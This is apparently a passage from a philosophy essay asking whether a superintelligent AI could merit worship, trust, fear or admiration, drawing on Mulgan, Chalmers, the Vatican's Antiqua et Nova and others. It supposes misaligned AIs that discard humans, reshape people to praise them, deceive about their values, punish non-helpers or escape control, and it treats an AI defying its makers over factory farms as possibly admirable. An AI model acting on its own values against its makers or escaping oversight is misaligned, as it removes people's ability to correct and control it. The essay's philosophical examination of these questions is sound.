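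| Is benevolent | Same | Meets the condition, which may not be sufficient | Has moral excellence but not perfection | We owe it thanks, but probably not worship | Both apply to total submission and grovelling, but not to trust we can withdraw |

Some of these verdicts follow from definitions. The four AIs differ only in their aims, so if power alone makes a being worthy of worship, they are all equally worthy. If only supreme power is enough, none of them is worthy, because a superintelligence is defined as far more capable than humans, not as all-powerful. All four fail Geach's test of being the source of everything, because people would have built them in a physical world that already existed.

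An AI that we build also cannot, by definition, have created humanity. Brecka points out that if making someone were enough to earn their worship, the AI would owe worship to us. Murphy thinks holiness consists in perfections such as unlimited knowledge. If so, a machine with any limits cannot be holy, however far it surpasses us.

Kant's objection to humbling ourselves before finite beings applies more clearly to a superintelligence than to God, since a superintelligence would be finite.

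McCoy accepts, for the sake of argument, that a being becomes worthy of worship once it surpasses the worshipper by enough. An AI has a better chance of qualifying on this view. A benevolent superintelligence might deserve some worship, though not the undivided worship due to a perfect being. Defenders of the view should probably accept this unless they set the threshold very high or add a condition, such as being the source of everything.

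Other verdicts do not follow from definitions alone. Someone who thinks worship requires goodness still has to show that an indifferent being cannot be good, and Murphy denies this of a perfect being. The objection from autonomy still depends on the total submission thesis, but nobody could answer it by appealing to an AI's goodness without first knowing the AI's values.

A misaligned AI that keeps people comfortable is the easiest to mistake for a benefactor. A post about AI worship on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities suggests that even an AI devoted to making paperclips would probably want a growing economy staffed by happy, well-regulated humans. A reader replied that such an AI could replace its human workers and customers with machines. If the reader is right, our comfort would last only as long as we were useful. Such an AI might also alter people to enjoy praising it, but that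 would not make it worthier of praise.

### Right values that leave us out

In *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, the philosopher Tim Mulgan questions whether an AI with morally right values would have to treat us well. He imagines beings as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a worm, and asks what they would think of us.

Mulgan contrasts Hume's view of values with Kant's. Humeans think that desires are beyond rational criticism, so superintelligences could want anything. Kantians, as he describes them, think that some things are worth wanting and others are not, so the desires of rational beings should converge as they learn more. Mulgan then argues roughly as follows:

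1. A superintelligence can be relied on to benefit us only if it understands from the inside what it is like to suffer, or to have one's goals thwarted.
2. A being that understands this must be a rational agent.
3. If the Kantians are right, the values of rational agents will converge.
4. Rational agents want knowledge, whatever else they want, so superintelligences will try to understand the universe properly.
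5. They may discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and give up their earlier goals for its sake.
6. We have no good reason to assume that this God or purpose has anything to do with human beings.

An AI designed to be friendly might therefore decide that humans do not matter and reluctantly disregard us. Mulgan concludes that trying to build a friendly superintelligence could leave us worse off than not trying.

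Someone could reject the claim that only a being with inner experience could reliably help us, since a thermostat keeps a room comfortable without feeling cold. Mulgan could reply that looking after people is much harder than heating a room, because it requires judging which of their achievements and relationships are good for them. But his conclusion does not depend entirely on the claim about inner experience. If Kantian convergence is even possible, a mind that finds the true values may find that they differ from ours.

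The less extreme cases are easier to accept. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* points out that humans do terrible things to each other and to other sentient creatures, so a superintelligence would need to behave much better than we do. Suppose one refused to help run factory farms, against the wishes of the company that built it. It would be misaligned with its makers, but many people would think its values were better than theirs. We could admire it for this, as we admire reformers whose own societies resented them.

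The extreme case is harder for those who think only goodness can be worshipped. If the true values really give humans no weight, an AI that destroyed us for their sake would be doing right. Worshippers usually want their god's purposes to succeed, so the AI's worshippers would have to want humanity gone. Mill would probably object that we learned the word "right" partly by learning not to kill people who have done no harm. If the AI's values permit killing them whenever they are in the way, it's unclear why we should call those values right. Mulgan could answer that humans have been wrong about morality before, and that any species able to form moral opinions might think morality was mostly about itself.

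That answer shows only that we could be mistaken. Moral progress has usually meant giving weight to beings that people had ignored, such as slaves and animals, which is some reason to doubt that the next discovery will be that humans don't count. We would also struggle to distinguish an AI that had discovered such values from one that had never cared about us, because both would set us aside and the second might claim to be the first. Reverence for the AI could be fitting in theory, but we would have no good reason to think so.

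Even if the AI had discovered a God, it would not follow that we should worship the AI, which would be more like a prophet than a god. We might ask the usual questions about the God it had found, including whether a God to whom we are irrelevant deserves anything from us.

### The maker of a simulated world

A superintelligence could not have created us, but it might create conscious beings inside a computer simulation. It would be their creator and have almost complete power over their world. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers asks whether we might live in a simulation ourselves, and whether the person running it would be a god.

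He thinks the simulator would not be a god, even if it were all-powerful, all-knowing and all-good. He holds that a god must be worthy of worship, and *An Australian philosopher's fascinating argument against God* quotes him as writing, "I do not think any being is worthy of worship." He would respect, admire and even be in awe of the God of the Bible, but would not feel bound to worship him.

The Christian essay that quotes this passage objects that Chalmers gives no argument for it, although most people throughout history have believed that some qualities merit worship. The essay adds that if we owe admiration in proportion to a being's greatness, an infinitely great being deserves infinite admiration, and it is unclear what Chalmers is still withholding. One answer is submission, which Rachels objected to, but Chalmers does not use Rachels's argument in the quoted passage. He also concludes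 that God is not worthy of worship because he does not feel bound to worship God. But something can merit a response that nobody is obliged to give, as Michelangelo's *David* does.

In interviews, Chalmers gives reasons that apply specifically to simulators. In *David Chalmers*, an interview by Sophie McBain (2022), he says the simulator need not be wise or benevolent and could be a teenager in the next universe up. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+*, he compares the simulator to a demiurge, a lesser god who made one world but is not in charge of everything. He thinks ethics and meaning come from ourselves and our relationships, not from whoever made us.

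These reasons are more persuasive than the general claim, and a theist can accept most of them. A simulator would depend on a physical world of its own, so it would fail Geach's test just as an AI would. Its character would also be in doubt. Schwitzgebel (2024) argues in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* that if our world is a simulation, the bad things in it seem to reflect its makers' cruelty or callous disregard. A believer could defend the simulator as sceptical theists defend God, by saying that it may have reasons we can't see. This defence is less plausible for a simulator with limited knowledge, which might not have thought about us.

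Drob (2023), in *Are you praying to a videogame God?*, also uses the simulation hypothesis as a thought experiment, and concludes that any defensible idea of the divine must be based on ethics and value rather than power. The thought experiment supports at least the point about power, because if a bored teenager could have all the power over our world that we attribute to its creator, that power cannot be what makes a creator divine.

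### Idols that can speak

Many religious people would reject AI worship regardless of the AI's character. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on AI, calls it idolatry to substitute something humans have made for God. The note warns that AI may be more seductive than the idols mocked in the Psalms, which had mouths but could not speak, because AI can speak, or seems to. It also quotes the Book of Wisdom, where the maker of an idol is better than the idol he worships because he has life and it never had any.

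The Vatican adds that people who deify AI are worshipping humanity, because humans design it, supply the material it learns from and keep it running. This reasonably describes an AI that mostly reflects our own thoughts, but it fits a misaligned superintelligence less well. If Bostrom is right, such a mind could have goals unlike any human's, so someone who revered it would not obviously be revering humanity. The argument from life also depends on the machine not being alive, and some philosophers, including Chalmers, think an AI could be conscious.

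But monotheists would consider it idolatry to worship even a living, conscious superintelligence, because it would be a created being and only God deserves worship. They would give the same reason for not worshipping angels.

Conscious Entities argues, without assuming that God exists, that we cannot sincerely think something superior to us if we made it. As it stands, this is wrong, because programmers have built chess programs that beat them easily, and teachers hope their pupils will surpass them. The blog also considers whether an AI might design itself, but replies that we could always pull the plug. That would not be true of the superintelligence that worries Bostrom.

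Anthony Levandowski, a pioneer of self-driving cars, founded the organisation Way of the Future to promote a "Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" and improve society by worshipping it. According to The New Atlantis' *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI*, the group attracted more publicity than followers, held no ceremonies or regular meetings, and closed in 2021.

The blog discusses why anyone would want to join. People might hope for favours or fear punishment, as in Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes those who did not help to create it. Both motives assume that the AI would care about human praise, as a vain ruler does. An AI whose only goal was to count sand would have no use for hymns. Even if it did punish people for not singing, the threat would be the same kind of reason as the demon's, and would not show that the AI deserves worship.

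The New Atlantis argues that people can worship technology without a church, by giving it their attention and time. It quotes internet users who describe AI models as machine gods or as a tentacled monster wearing a smiling mask. These descriptions resemble Otto's account of the holy as something that both terrifies and attracts, but they are evidence of how people feel about the machines, not of whether the machines are holy. It seems a mistake to count heavy use as worship, since someone who talks to a chatbot all day may be lonely or addicted without thinking of it as higher than herself. The essay is more convincing when it warns against the opposite error, domination. It compares people who enjoy absolute power over lifelike machines to slave owners, because Thomas Jefferson thought that slavery corrupted the slave owner's character.

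### The case for deferring to superior minds

Some people think we should welcome minds better than ours and let them decide some things for us. One argument is that people wage wars, neglect future generations, and often fail to do what they know is right. If a superintelligence reasoned better and had no selfish interests, refusing its guidance might be vanity.

Another argument is that our values have no special claim on the future. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* discusses the economist Robin Hanson's accusation that people worried about AI treat AIs as alien and seek too much control over the values that will shape the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. A generation that had permanently fixed its values in 1700 would have greatly wronged its descendants.

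Conscious Entities is more optimistic and suggests that moral behaviour is ultimately rational, so a superintelligent AI should behave well without praise or sacrifices. If this is right, deferring to the AI would be fairly safe, but the AI would not need our worship.

Letting an AI carry out a task is different from letting it govern, but the first can turn into the second. A passenger trusts a driverless car with her life for half an hour, but she chooses the destination and can take a bus tomorrow. If AI systems came to run the courts, the power grid and the army, each might only be carrying out a task, but people could lose the ability to dismiss them and would then be under the kind of power Sparrow objects to, even if every decision was wise.

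The case for deference is strongest where we can check the results and change our minds. It is weaker for a superintelligence whose aims we do not know, because it would use its skill to pursue those aims, which may not be ours. Hanson may be right that we should not impose our present values on the future, but that does not justify letting an AI impose whatever values it happens to have. Even justified deference is not worship, since a patient can follow all her surgeon's advice about her heart without praising him or thinking she is worth less than he is.

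### Fear, caution and limited admiration

An indifferent superintelligence would merit fear, because it would be dangerous to anyone in its way. So would one that kept people comfortable only while they were useful. A truly benevolent one might not merit fear, but caution could still be sensible, because it depends on what we know as well as on what the AI is like. Until we had good evidence of its aims, we would have reason to limit its power and keep the ability to switch it off.

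Resentment is harder to justify. Mulgan observes that a machine could be superintelligent in practice, meaning extremely good at getting results, without conscious goals or any understanding of values. If such a machine destroyed a city, blaming it might make no more sense than blaming a flood. Its lack of conscious goals and understanding would also count against worshipping it, if Bayne and Nagasawa are right that, strictly speaking, we can worship only agents.

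Admiration could still be fitting if we limited it to the qualities and achievements that deserved it. A chess player can find a program's queen sacrifice beautiful without supposing that the program is brave. We could admire a superintelligence for an elegant proof or an ingenious design, and be in awe of how much it understood. We could even admire the plan by which it escaped our control, as a general may admire an enemy's strategy while trying to defeat it.
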